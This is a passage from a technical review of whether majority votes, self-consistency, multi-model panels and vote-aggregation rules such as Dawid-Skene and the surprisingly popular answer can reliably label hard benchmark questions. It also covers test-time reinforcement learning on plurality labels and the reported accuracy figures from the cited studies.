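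Hu's agents were mostly small open models that saw only vote counts, and arguments might have helped them more. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a small model exchange their reasoning over three rounds on hard problem sets. This debate was no more accurate than having each agent recheck its own work alone, and it used two to three times as much text. Agents adopted the majority answer up to 85.5% of the time, depending on the model and task. The share of problems that at least one agent got right exceeded the plurality's accuracy by up to 32 percentage points.

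In the experiments in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), telling agents that they would earn a payoff for correct answers did not significantly reduce how often they switched from right answers to wrong ones, and in many cases they made more of these switches.

Discussion sometimes corrects a group's wrong consensus. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that this was rare but contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change. On average, though, the gains and losses may cancel. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that, in a model where agents update their beliefs from one another's answers, an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round. The paper's experiments also showed nearly flat averages. A flat average is compatible with Hu's result, since groups that start right can gain as much as groups that start wrong lose.

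Voters who all agree after a discussion may simply have adopted the answer that was ahead at the start. Anyone who wants to use agreement as evidence for a label should therefore record each voter's answer before any discussion.

### Whether mixed panels help

A common reply to these findings is that a panel of sufficiently different models still beats a single model, at least on easier questions. Hossain and colleagues tested this with judges that picked the better of two responses. The table gives results for two datasets, RewardBench, which covers general tasks, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers safety. The correlations and effective votes are for RewardBench only.

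| Panel | ρ | Effective votes | RewardBench: average judge / vote | PKU-SafeRLHF: average judge / vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% / 70.5% | 65% / 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% / 93.3% | 71% / 68.0% |
| Those 3 and 3 Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 89% / 90.0% | 68% / 67.3% |
| All 11 models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% / 91.5% | 67% / 71.3% |

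Adding the five weak models to the six strong ones doubled the effective number of votes and raised the vote's accuracy on both datasets. The weak models were usually wrong on different examples from the strong ones. But on RewardBench, the three strongest models alone did better than the full panel. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where every panel matched the reference labels less often, the full panel did best, but it only equalled the average accuracy of those three models.

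Other results also give the reply modest support. Li and colleagues found that replacing one or two of the strongest models in a small panel with weaker but less redundant ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, though they needed labelled data to find the replacements. In Kohli's study, unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time and divided ones 63%, so agreement was informative even among correlated judges. The best single judge did about as well as all nine together on one task and better on two others, but identifying that judge requires trusted labels, which the makers of a very hard benchmark may not have.

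On the hardest questions, more independence among voters can make a majority vote less accurate. If 11 voters each have a 40% chance of being right on a yes/no question, their majority is right 25% of the time when they vote independently and 40% of the time when they all copy one member.

When there are more than two possible answers, a mixed panel can also help by splitting the wrong votes. Suppose models A and B each give the correct answer 30% of the time. Half of A's answers are a particular mistake X, half of B's are a different mistake Y, and the rest are scattered. A large vote by A alone picks X, and one by B alone picks Y. If each model supplies half of the votes, the correct answer wins with 30%, while X and Y get 25% each.

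This advantage disappears if B switches just over a fifth of its Y answers to X, because X then overtakes the correct answer. A mixed panel can therefore correct the vote on a hard question only if its members favour different mistakes. Tieman and Markou's measure of writing patterns may help to find such members, since it predicted shared errors best on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether panels chosen this way vote more accurately.

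## Repeated answers from one model on hard questions

Asking one model the same question many times is simpler than assembling a panel of models that tend to make different mistakes. But self-consistency can supply labels for hard questions only if the plurality answer is usually right, or if the agreement rate shows when it is wrong. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly with small models and often on GPQA Diamond.

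### Backfires on GPQA Diamond

A question is a backfire if a vote over many samples is less accurate on it than a single sample. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* drew 64 answers from two models to each of the 198 four-option questions. The models have 7 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
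| Accuracy of a vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions that backfired | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

After seeing the effect on 47 of the questions, the author predicted that at least a third of the other 151 would backfire for each model. The actual rates were 60.3% and 65.6%.

Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average if its total gains exceed its total losses. In a hypothetical set of ten questions, the model is right 15% of the time on six of them and some wrong answer is more common, so a very large vote is always wrong and loses 15 points on each. On the other four, the model is right 65% of the time, so the vote is always right and gains 35 points on each. Average accuracy therefore rises from 35% to 40%.

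Averages can also hide losses when another method overrules the vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* tested replacing the majority answer with answers from executed programs at various agreement thresholds. The thresholds gave similar gains in accuracy but differed in how many correct answers the programs replaced with wrong ones.

A high backfire rate is almost inevitable for a weak model. When a large vote is wrong, some single samples are usually still right, so voting has lowered accuracy on that question, even if only from 3% to zero. The votes were wrong on about 63% of questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama, which accounts for most of the backfires. These error rates matter more for labelling than the backfire rates, because an answer key made from either model's votes would have been wrong that often. Llama's single answers were barely better than guessing, so Qwen's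 result is more informative.

A benchmark maker could still use votes if some cheap signal identified the questions on which they fail. To see how much such a signal could be worth, the author used the true answers to pick the best number of samples for each question, from 1 to 64. That gave accuracies of 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, though these are somewhat inflated because the same samples served both to choose the number and to score the result. The author then tested two rules that need no true answers:

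- **Agreement gate:** draw eight samples and accept their plurality answer if at least 75% of them agree. Otherwise vote over 64.
- **Entropy gate:** draw four samples and measure how spread out the model's probabilities were at each step of writing. If the average spread is low, accept the plurality answer. Otherwise vote over 64.

Neither rule changed accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points compared with always voting over 64 samples, although the agreement gate used about a third fewer samples. High agreement did not reliably indicate a correct answer. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the plurality answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama reached that level of agreement on only 35 questions, and its plurality answer was right on 28.6% of them, compared with 30.4% of the questions where agreement was below 50%.

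The first version of the paper attributed both failures to the models' confidence not tracking correctness. The second version withdrew this explanation. A typical response was about 600 tokens (words or word fragments) long, and only one token was the answer letter. The average spread therefore mostly reflected how predictable the prose was.

The author measured Qwen's confidence at the answer letter and found that it was usually extreme. Even in samples that disagreed with the plurality, Qwen typically favoured its chosen letter over the next best by odds of more than 700 million to one. Across the whole benchmark, Qwen was slightly more confident in correct samples than in incorrect ones. But a vote has to compare samples for the same question, and among those the author could detect no difference in confidence between correct and incorrect samples.

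The author still cannot explain why the agreement gate failed. In the paper's third version, the author also withdrew conclusions about a way to estimate the best number of samples, because they changed with the random seed.

### Agreement as a confidence score

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (July 2026), Ding tested the agreement rate as a measure of confidence on larger models. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course sampled answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. They used questions from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. The data has 5,300 entries of 50 samples each, or 265,000 samples in total. The table covers GPQA.

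| Model | Entries with agreement of at least 0.8 | Wrong among those | Wrong among all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason in writing | 59% | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model but no more accurate than mini. Keeping only its high-agreement entries lowered its error rate by four points, from 52% to 48%. The same filter lowered mini's error rate by 12 points, or 14 when mini reasoned in writing.

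The rank correlation between agreement and a correct plurality answer was positive in all 12 comparisons but never strong, ranging from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. What Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues call bewilderment may explain why agreement was more informative on AIME. A model that is only guessing can scatter its answers over a thousand numbers on AIME but only four letters on GPQA.

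The participants wrote their own prompts, yet many of the confident errors recurred. On 28% of the GPQA questions put to GPT-4.1, every participant who tried the question got samples that agreed with each other at least 80% of the time but were correct at most 30% of the time. Repeating the vote, even with a reworded prompt, would not have exposed those errors.

Part of the agreement came from the position of the options rather than their content. When Ding re-asked 48 GPQA questions with the options shuffled, GPT-4.1's plurality answer stayed the same under every ordering for only 56% of them, and mini's for 35%. Both models chose option D less often than the other letters, whatever it contained. Shuffling is therefore a simple way to catch some false agreement on multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't help when the model chooses a wrong answer because of its content.

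A smaller check on three of Anthropic's Claude models, with ten samples per question, found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent but slightly more accurate overall, and was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions.

Agreement was more useful for saving effort. In a simulation, stopping as soon as the samples reached a consensus cut their number by 60% and left the error rate unchanged. A maker who already trusts a model's votes can therefore collect fewer of them.

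Nobody recorded the exact model versions that the participants used. In a rerun on 48 questions with recorded versions, GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than mini did, at the same accuracy. Ding also warns that a few GPQA questions may be ambiguous or have wrong answer keys, so some of the confident errors may not have been errors.

### Why wrong answers agree

Strong agreement on a wrong answer might mean that the samples are somehow linked, or only that each one separately has a high chance of making the same mistake. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to estimate how much the second possibility explains. Their method has four steps:

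1. Set aside one vote whose plurality answer was wrong.
2. From the other votes on the same question, estimate how often the model gives the correct answer and each wrong one.
3. Simulate many votes by drawing independent samples with those probabilities, and keep the simulated votes that come out wrong.
4. Divide the average agreement rate of the simulated wrong votes by that of the real ones.

A ratio of 1 means that the agreement can be fully explained by some wrong answers being more likely than others on each question. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, the published figures imply an average agreement rate of about 86% in real wrong votes and 79% in simulated ones, which gives a ratio of 0.92. The simulated rate would be below 40% if the mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options.

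Across the GPT-4.1 models and prompts, the ratio was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. Zhang and colleagues also ran their own votes with five open models, using 32 samples per vote, and found ratios very close to or slightly above 1 on both benchmarks. Most of the agreement in wrong votes therefore comes from what Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues call deceptiveness, where the model is more likely to give one particular wrong answer than the correct one, and requires no link between the samples. This may also partly explain why the agreement gate failed, since a high agreement rate shows only that the model gives one answer a much higher probability than the others.

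The lower ratios on AIME may be due to the participants' different prompts. If each prompt makes a different wrong answer more likely, samples will agree more within one participant's vote than between votes, and estimates from the other votes will understate the agreement within that vote. When Zhang and colleagues let the model's answer preferences vary between votes, the simulation more than closed the gap. But they polled the open models with one fixed procedure, so the difference between those models and GPT-4.1 could come from the models or from the prompts. The analysis also does not explain why a model prefers a particular wrong answer.

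### Unanimous and wrong

A strict benchmark maker might accept a label only if every sample agrees. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how well this works on medical questions. It studied a system in which a model answers each question eight times and, if the answers differ, looks up documents and tries again, for up to eight rounds. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B's first eight answers were unanimous, and how often those unanimous answers were wrong.

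| Question set | Unanimous in the first round | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, 100 of 746 votes were wrong. On MedXpertQA's expert-level questions, the whole system did little better than guessing. Requiring unanimity would thus produce a flawed but usable answer key for the easier exams and a mostly wrong one for MedXpertQA, where expert labels are hardest to get.

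Agreement that took longer to form was less reliable. On MedQA, the error rate rose from 13.4% for questions settled in the first round to 58.2% for those settled in the fourth. The system stops as soon as the answers match, and in later rounds it prompts the model for a less uncertain answer. Nearly every question therefore ended in unanimity, and the final agreement rate separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. To separate them better, the researchers had to compare the reasons behind the votes and show the model evidence against its answer.

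### Reasoning and stronger models

All three models in the medical study have about 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models of 2026. There are signs that better models make fewer unanimous mistakes. One of the three, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, was trained for medical reasoning, and only 6.2% of its unanimous votes on MedQA were wrong.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of reasoning by comparing models with themselves. Two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, answered 1,171 problems eight times each with their extended reasoning mode switched on, and eight times with it off. Reasoning had two opposite effects:

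- Wrong answers coincided more often in all ten comparisons. On GPQA Diamond, the chance that two wrong answers by the larger model matched rose from 61% to 74%.
- There were fewer problems on which less than half of the samples were correct. Their share fell from 37% to 14% on average, though the smallest improvement was on GPQA Diamond.

A model that reasons produces fewer wrong labels, but its samples agree more on the wrong ones that remain. Althoubi tested seven methods that give more weight to confident samples, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. None beat a plain majority vote after correcting for the number of tests.

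*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors a model repeats in every sample stay as common or become more common as models get larger. It also reports that four types of error detector had trouble with these errors.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* cites a related result for stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Researchers reworded the questions without changing their meaning and found that 60% of errors had a consistency of at least 0.8. With one answer in ten wrong, the models would make consistent mistakes on about 6 questions in 100, so high agreement would still be a good sign that an answer is correct on such a test. But if a benchmark maker kept only the questions that these models fail, the models' mistakes would be consistent on most of them.

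### Training on the plurality answer

Developers also use plurality answers to train models on questions whose answers nobody has supplied. The best-known method is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), introduced in 2025. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works:

1. Sample many responses to a question, for example 64.
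2. Treat the plurality answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each response with that answer and 0 to every other response.
4. Adjust the model so that rewarded responses become more likely.
5. Repeat with the adjusted model.

In the earlier example, the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct answer 30% of the time, with the rest scattered, so a large vote usually picks the wrong answer. When it does, each response with that answer earns a reward of 1, and every other response, including the correct ones, earns 0. Training on these rewards pushes the wrong answer above 40% and the correct one below 30%, so the wrong answer is more likely to win the next vote, and by a larger margin.

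Liao and colleagues call the end state "false-popular mode collapse" and warn that a model is even harder to correct once it gets there. The agreement rate rises during training whether the favoured answer is right or wrong, so anyone who later uses the trained model to label questions should not treat its high agreement as new evidence that its answers are correct.

Votes with little support can have an especially strong effect. A common training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for the same question. If a share f of the responses earn the reward, *What If Consensus Lies?* shows that each of them is reinforced with strength

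√((1 − f) / f).

A rewarded response counts for more when fewer responses agree. Its weight is 2 when only 20% of the responses agree, 1.2 when 40% agree and 0.33 when 90% agree. When all of them agree, the weight is zero because no response did better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the vote.

Weak votes also give the least accurate labels, as in the votes that Chen, Xiao and colleagues collected from Qwen3-4B. A vote counts as usable if at least half of the eight attempts gave the same answer.

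| Training problems | Votes that were usable | Correct among usable votes |
|---|---|---|
| All 29,434 | 91% | 87% |
| The 9,218 on which at most six attempts agreed | 72% | 69% |

The overall figure of 87% therefore overstates the accuracy of the labels that matter most in training. Many of the correct labels come from unanimous votes, which have no effect under GRPO. In response, Chen, Xiao and colleagues had the model write easier related problems and learn from those instead.

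TTRL can still raise accuracy a great deal, because when the most common answer is correct, the same loop reinforces it. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 33% to 73% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 8% to 16% on the harder AIME 2024. It also raised Qwen3-4B from 0% to 36% on AIME 2024.

Some of that last gain probably came from learning to finish within the limit of 2,560 tokens per response. Chen, Xiao and colleagues list a starting accuracy of 26% for Qwen3-4B on the same competition, with its reasoning mode off and a much higher token limit. In their comparison, TTRL improved the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by less than one point.

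Training can tolerate some wrong labels if the correct ones outweigh them, but in an answer key every wrong label distorts the scores.

Several teams have tried to filter the labels. "What If Consensus Lies?" keeps a label only if at least 37.5% of the samples give the plurality answer and that answer leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. The method also steers the model away from answers that are both rare and generated with above-average uncertainty.

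With 32 samples per question, this filter raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025 from 16.8% under TTRL to 26.9%. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the model's accuracy peaked at 14.5% under TTRL and then fell, but reached 41.6% with the filter. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, however, the filter lowered accuracy on Minerva by two to four points. On GPQA, neither model scored above 26% under TTRL, with or without the filter, and guessing among the four options gives 25%.

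These thresholds would reject the vote in the 40-to-30 example, since the lead is only ten points. They would accept most of GPT-4.1's wrong votes on GPQA, which had an average agreement rate of about 86%.

A gentler approach keeps every label but learns more cautiously from weak votes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, built such a method after dividing the errors of a vote into two kinds. If V is the chance that the sampled vote differs from the model's most probable answer, then on a question with two possible answers

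P(wrong label) = V if the most probable answer is correct, and 1 − V if it is not.

More samples reduce random variation in the votes (V), which helps only if the model's most probable answer is correct. The method addresses only V because, without outside information, a decisive wrong majority looks as reliable as a decisive correct one. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 tests, so reducing V is worthwhile even when the model's answer probabilities stay the same.

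The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, warning that training signals become more vulnerable to correlated errors as they depend less on independent evidence. Liao and colleagues added some independent evidence by having a second model turn each response into a short program and run it. They gave extra votes to responses whose answers matched the program's output. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024 from 15.8% under TTRL to 20.8%. On MATH-500, the relative gain over TTRL grew from 0.2% on the easiest problems to 4.3% on the hardest, where wrong majorities were most common.

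## Voting rules meant to work when the majority is wrong

Running a program adds evidence that the votes do not contain. Another approach, which takes less work, is to count the same votes differently, so that a minority can win if its members seem more accurate, more confident or better informed. These rules can pick the correct answer only if at least one voter gave it, and each rule assumes something about how the voters who are right differ from those who are wrong.

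### Estimating how reliable each rater is

Anyone who knows the raters' accuracies can calculate the best weights for their votes. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the weight of a rater who is right with probability x on questions with K options:

w = ln[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)].

The rule adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the answer with the largest total. On a yes/no question, a rater who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94 and one who is right 70% of the time has 0.85, so one 95% rater outvotes three 70% raters. If the raters err independently given the true answer, no other rule is right more often. When raters are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the rule becomes a plain vote, so it cannot improve on self-consistency, where every vote comes from the same model.

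Measuring a rater's accuracy normally requires true answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the accuracies and the true answers together. They had patient records in mind, where the true response may not be available. Their method works as follows:

1. Give every question a provisional label, usually the majority answer.
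2. Treat these labels as correct, and count how often each rater gives each answer when the label is yes and when it is no. These counts give the rater's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each label, which gives more weight to raters who seem reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The key assumption in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) is that annotators' answers are independent given the true answer. The method also needs the same possible answers to recur from question to question. A doctor's tendency to mistake benign lesions for malignant ones shows up across many lesions, but each free-form exam question has its own set of possible mistakes.

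Agreement can reveal accuracy because accurate raters agree with one another more often. Suppose each rater's accuracy on yes/no questions is the same whichever answer is true. Let aᵢ be the probability that rater i is right minus the probability that rater i is wrong, and let cᵢⱼ be the rate at which raters i and j agree minus the rate at which they disagree. If their errors are independent, then, by a formula in *DP-SSL* (2021),

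cᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ, and so, with three raters, a₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃.

If rater 1 agrees with each of the other two raters on 66% of questions, and those two agree with each other on 58%, then c₁₂ and c₁₃ are 0.32, c₂₃ is 0.16, and a₁² is 0.64. So a₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. Either the three raters are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time, or they are right 10%, 30% and 30% of the time and every label is reversed. As with two raters, the votes fit both solutions equally well.

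The starting point usually decides which of the two solutions the method reaches. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) describes majority voting as a natural and common way to start. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) assumes at the start that most annotators label consistently, which also keeps the labels from swapping. Both choices favour the solution in which most raters are right. That solution has the labels reversed if most raters are wrong on most questions, as the open models were on the yes/no part of Humanity's Last Exam.

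*Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*, part of the documentation for the NTQR software package, describes a test in which three commercial models checked 281 worked answers to arithmetic problems for mistakes. By the published counts, the majority verdict was right on only 83. A calculation that assumes the models' errors are independent gave two possible shares of answers with mistakes, 78% and 22%. The true share was 84%, and the documentation used the true labels to choose between the two solutions. The models' errors were almost uncorrelated, so near-independence is not enough to determine which solution is right. The calculation also estimated one accuracy at 104%, which is impossible and showed that the errors were not exactly independent.

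The method can give poor labels when raters share errors, even if every rater is better than chance. Suppose five raters answer yes/no questions. Three of them always give the same answer as one another and are right 60% of the time. The other two are each right 80% of the time and err independently of everyone else. The majority always follows the group of three, so step 2 estimates that those three are always right and that each of the others is right only 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). Step 3 then changes nothing, and the method stops with labels that are 60% correct. The labels would be 83% correct if they matched the two independent raters whenever those two agree, and the group of three otherwise.

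Adding raters does not always help. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, describe a case in which every judge is better than chance but the judges are sometimes wrong together. They prove that in this case a rule that assumes the judges are independent gets a fixed share of items wrong, however many judges vote.

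Their own method also estimates how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together for each possible true label, without being given the true labels. With six model judges, it was more accurate than a weighted vote that assumes independence on all three tasks: 90% against 82% for judging relevance, 79% against 72% for toxicity, and 68% against 61% for checking summaries. These gains are large, but each task had only two possible labels and at least 1,000 similar items to learn from. Questions in a very hard benchmark are rarely that similar.

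Kohli tested the Dawid–Skene method on the panel of nine models whose votes together were equivalent to about two independent votes. The first three datasets in the table concern inferences between sentences, and RewardBench involves judging which of two responses is better.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
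| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Even when Kohli used true labels to weight each judge by its accuracy, the vote improved by at most 0.2 points.

Ai and colleagues estimated four models' accuracies from how often their answers coincided, and used the estimates to weight the models' votes. The weighted vote beat the plain one by 0.5 to 1.5 points on three datasets. They also tested it on questions from MMLU, a four-option exam, that at least two of the models had answered with the same wrong option. The plain vote was right on 17% of these questions and the weighted vote on 25%, the same as random guessing would give.

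Hossain and colleagues found that the best voting method also depends on whether errors are common to most judges or concentrated in a smaller group. They recommend using trusted examples to choose a method before applying it to new data.

### Weighting votes by confidence

A voter can also report how likely their answer is to be right. A confidence-weighted vote adds up the confidence behind each answer and picks the answer with the largest total. Another version picks the answer whose supporters are most confident on average.

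Both versions need the voters who are right on a question to be more confident than those who are wrong on the same question. It is not enough for a voter to be more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, since that raises or lowers the totals for all of a question's answers together. In the earlier GPQA tests, Qwen's confidence did not meet this condition.

The minority must also be confident enough, relative to the majority, to make up for having fewer votes. If 70% of voters choose the wrong answer with an average confidence of 60%, that answer scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The other 30% can add at most 0.30 to the right answer's score, even if they are completely certain.

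Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, prove a more general limit. Even if every voter reasons perfectly, no rule that uses only votes and confidence can always identify the correct answer. Their illustration has two questions:

- Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? (No, Harrisburg is.)
- Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? (Yes.)

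In the model, two thirds of voters answer yes to each of two questions, with 67% confidence, and one third answer no, with 83% confidence. The correct answers to the two questions differ, but any rule that uses only votes and confidence levels must give the same answer to both, so it gets one wrong.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues solve this problem by asking voters about one another. Their rule has three steps:

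1. Ask each voter for an answer.
2. Ask each voter to predict what share of the others will give each answer.
3. Choose the answer whose actual share is higher than the average prediction.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues work through the Philadelphia question with round numbers. Suppose 80% of voters know only that Philadelphia is a large, famous city in Pennsylvania. They answer yes and expect 95% of people to agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg. They answer no, but they also know that the mistake is common and expect 80% of people to say yes. The average prediction for yes is

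0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%.

Only 80% of voters say "yes", fewer than predicted. "No" gets 20% of the votes, more than the predicted 8%, so it wins even though most voters rejected it.

The rule also separates the two questions in the model of Prelec and colleagues, where two thirds of voters say yes to each. Voters predict on average that 81% will say yes to the Philadelphia question and 42% to the Columbia question, so yes is less common than predicted for Philadelphia and more common than predicted for Columbia.

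To see why this works, suppose voters know roughly how people would vote if Philadelphia were the capital and how they would vote if it were not, but are unsure which is true. More people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital. An uncertain voter predicts a vote share between the two possible ones, so the average prediction is too low for the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues prove this for yes/no questions with an unlimited number of ideal voters, provided that some vote incorrectly. With more than two options, several answers can get more votes than predicted, so the rule needs a further calculation based on how the voters for each answer predict the votes for the others.

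In practice, the rule can overturn a wrong majority only if an informed minority exists and expects to be outvoted. If the Harrisburg voters had assumed that most people knew the capital, and had predicted only 20% for yes, the average prediction for yes would have been 80%. That equals the actual share of yes votes, so the rule could not have chosen an answer.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including statements about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions judged by dermatologists and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which voters also gave their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote.

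The gains varied with how well voters predicted the majority's view. Errors fell by 48% on state capitals, where every statement named a state's most populous city as its capital, so the test was full of mistakes like the Philadelphia one. Errors fell by only 14% on general knowledge. Voters predicted a split between 40:60 and 60:40 on 81% of those questions, so their predictions gave the rule little useful information.

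Experts can benefit from the surprisingly popular rule too, as the art prices show. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, while a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Most of them assumed that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared assumption once per voter. The surprisingly popular rule called a work expensive with only about a quarter of the votes, instead of half.

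Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule cannot go beyond the evidence its voters have. If that evidence is misleading, the best-supported answer may still be wrong.

### Testing the rules on language models

*Machine Truth Serum* (Luo and Liu, 2019) adapted the idea to machine-learning classifiers and reported better results than majority voting. It is less clear whether the idea suits language models. Repeated samples from one model differ by chance, not because some draw on more knowledge than others, so it is hard to see where an informed minority would come from.

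A panel of different models could contain a well-informed minority, but if most of its members are already right, the surprisingly popular rule may discard good evidence. Ai and colleagues simulated four models that answered two-option questions correctly 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The majority vote was right 85% of the time, and a version of the surprisingly popular rule was right 80% of the time. This version estimated the models' predictions of each other's answers from how often those answers coincided, instead of asking the models for them.

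Denisov-Blanch and colleagues ran the broadest test, with five open models of 4 to 235 billion parameters. They drew 25 samples per question from each model at each of two randomness settings, and also pooled the models into panels with 125 votes. They compared five rules:

- the majority vote
- the answer given with the highest confidence
- the confidence-weighted vote
- a vote that weights each answer by its predicted popularity
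- the surprisingly popular rule, for which each model predicted what percentage of language models would say yes

The questions all had two possible answers and came from four sources: 100 factual questions from BoolQ, 100 common-sense scenarios from Com2Sense, 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training data ended, and 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of a single sample, the majority vote and the surprisingly popular rule, in that order, at the higher randomness setting.

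| Model | BoolQ | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61% / 61% / 60% | 27% / 29% / 29% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 74% / 80% / 80% | 10% / 12% / 11% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 80% / 80% / 82% | 12% / 9% / 8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% / 77% / 76% | 28% / 25% / 23% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70% / 70% / 72% | 21% / 20% / 25% |

No rule consistently beat a single sample. Confidence weighting, for example, raised GPT-oss-120B from 80% to 84% on BoolQ but lowered Qwen3-32B from 28% to 17% on Humanity's Last Exam. On the forecasting questions, every rule did about as well as guessing. We can learn little about the rules from that result, since no way of counting votes can help if none of the votes contains information about the answer.

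On Com2Sense, majority voting lowered accuracy by 23 to 24 points for three of the four models tested. The three losses are so similar that some of the drop may come from the scoring rather than the voting.

Inverting the surprisingly popular rule, so that it chose the answer that was less popular than predicted, gave an accuracy of 80% (28 of 35) on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The normal rule must then have been right on about 20%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 5.7% (2 of 35) for this subset, which is probably the accuracy of the pooled majority vote. If so, reversing that vote would have scored 94%, and the inverted rule's 80% reflects how these questions were selected more than any insight in the predictions. This would also explain why the researchers report large gains for the normal rule in their appendix but describe it as misleading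 in the main text, since 20% is well above 5.7% and well below guessing.

Nobody could have known in advance that the rule needed inverting. On the other benchmarks, the inverted rule did no better than chance. The models were good at predicting how other models would vote, but those predictions did not indicate whether the vote was right.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used the random strings described earlier to check whether models agree only because they share knowledge. They measured the correlations with Cohen's kappa, so fixed preferences for certain letters cannot explain them. The pattern was similar with and without randomness in the models' answers. This is good evidence that models can agree without shared knowledge of a subject, but it does not measure how many of their mistakes on real questions arise this way.

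The study is a limited guide to labelling hard benchmarks. Its Humanity's Last Exam subset has only 35 questions, so the results are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 11% to 40% for Qwen3-32B's majority vote. The subset is also unusually unfavourable to any rule that relies on models' answers, because its questions were selected for being hard for earlier models. Even the sets of 100 questions are too small to rule out gains of a few points.

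A plain vote can work better on free-form questions than on yes/no questions, because wrong answers can scatter, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues regard yes/no questions as the most favourable case for voting. Their own data on free-form mathematics only partly support this objection. When the most frequent answer to a problem from the MATH benchmark was wrong, it accounted for 65–87% of all wrong responses, depending on the model. On the harder AIME problems, the share was 20–63%.

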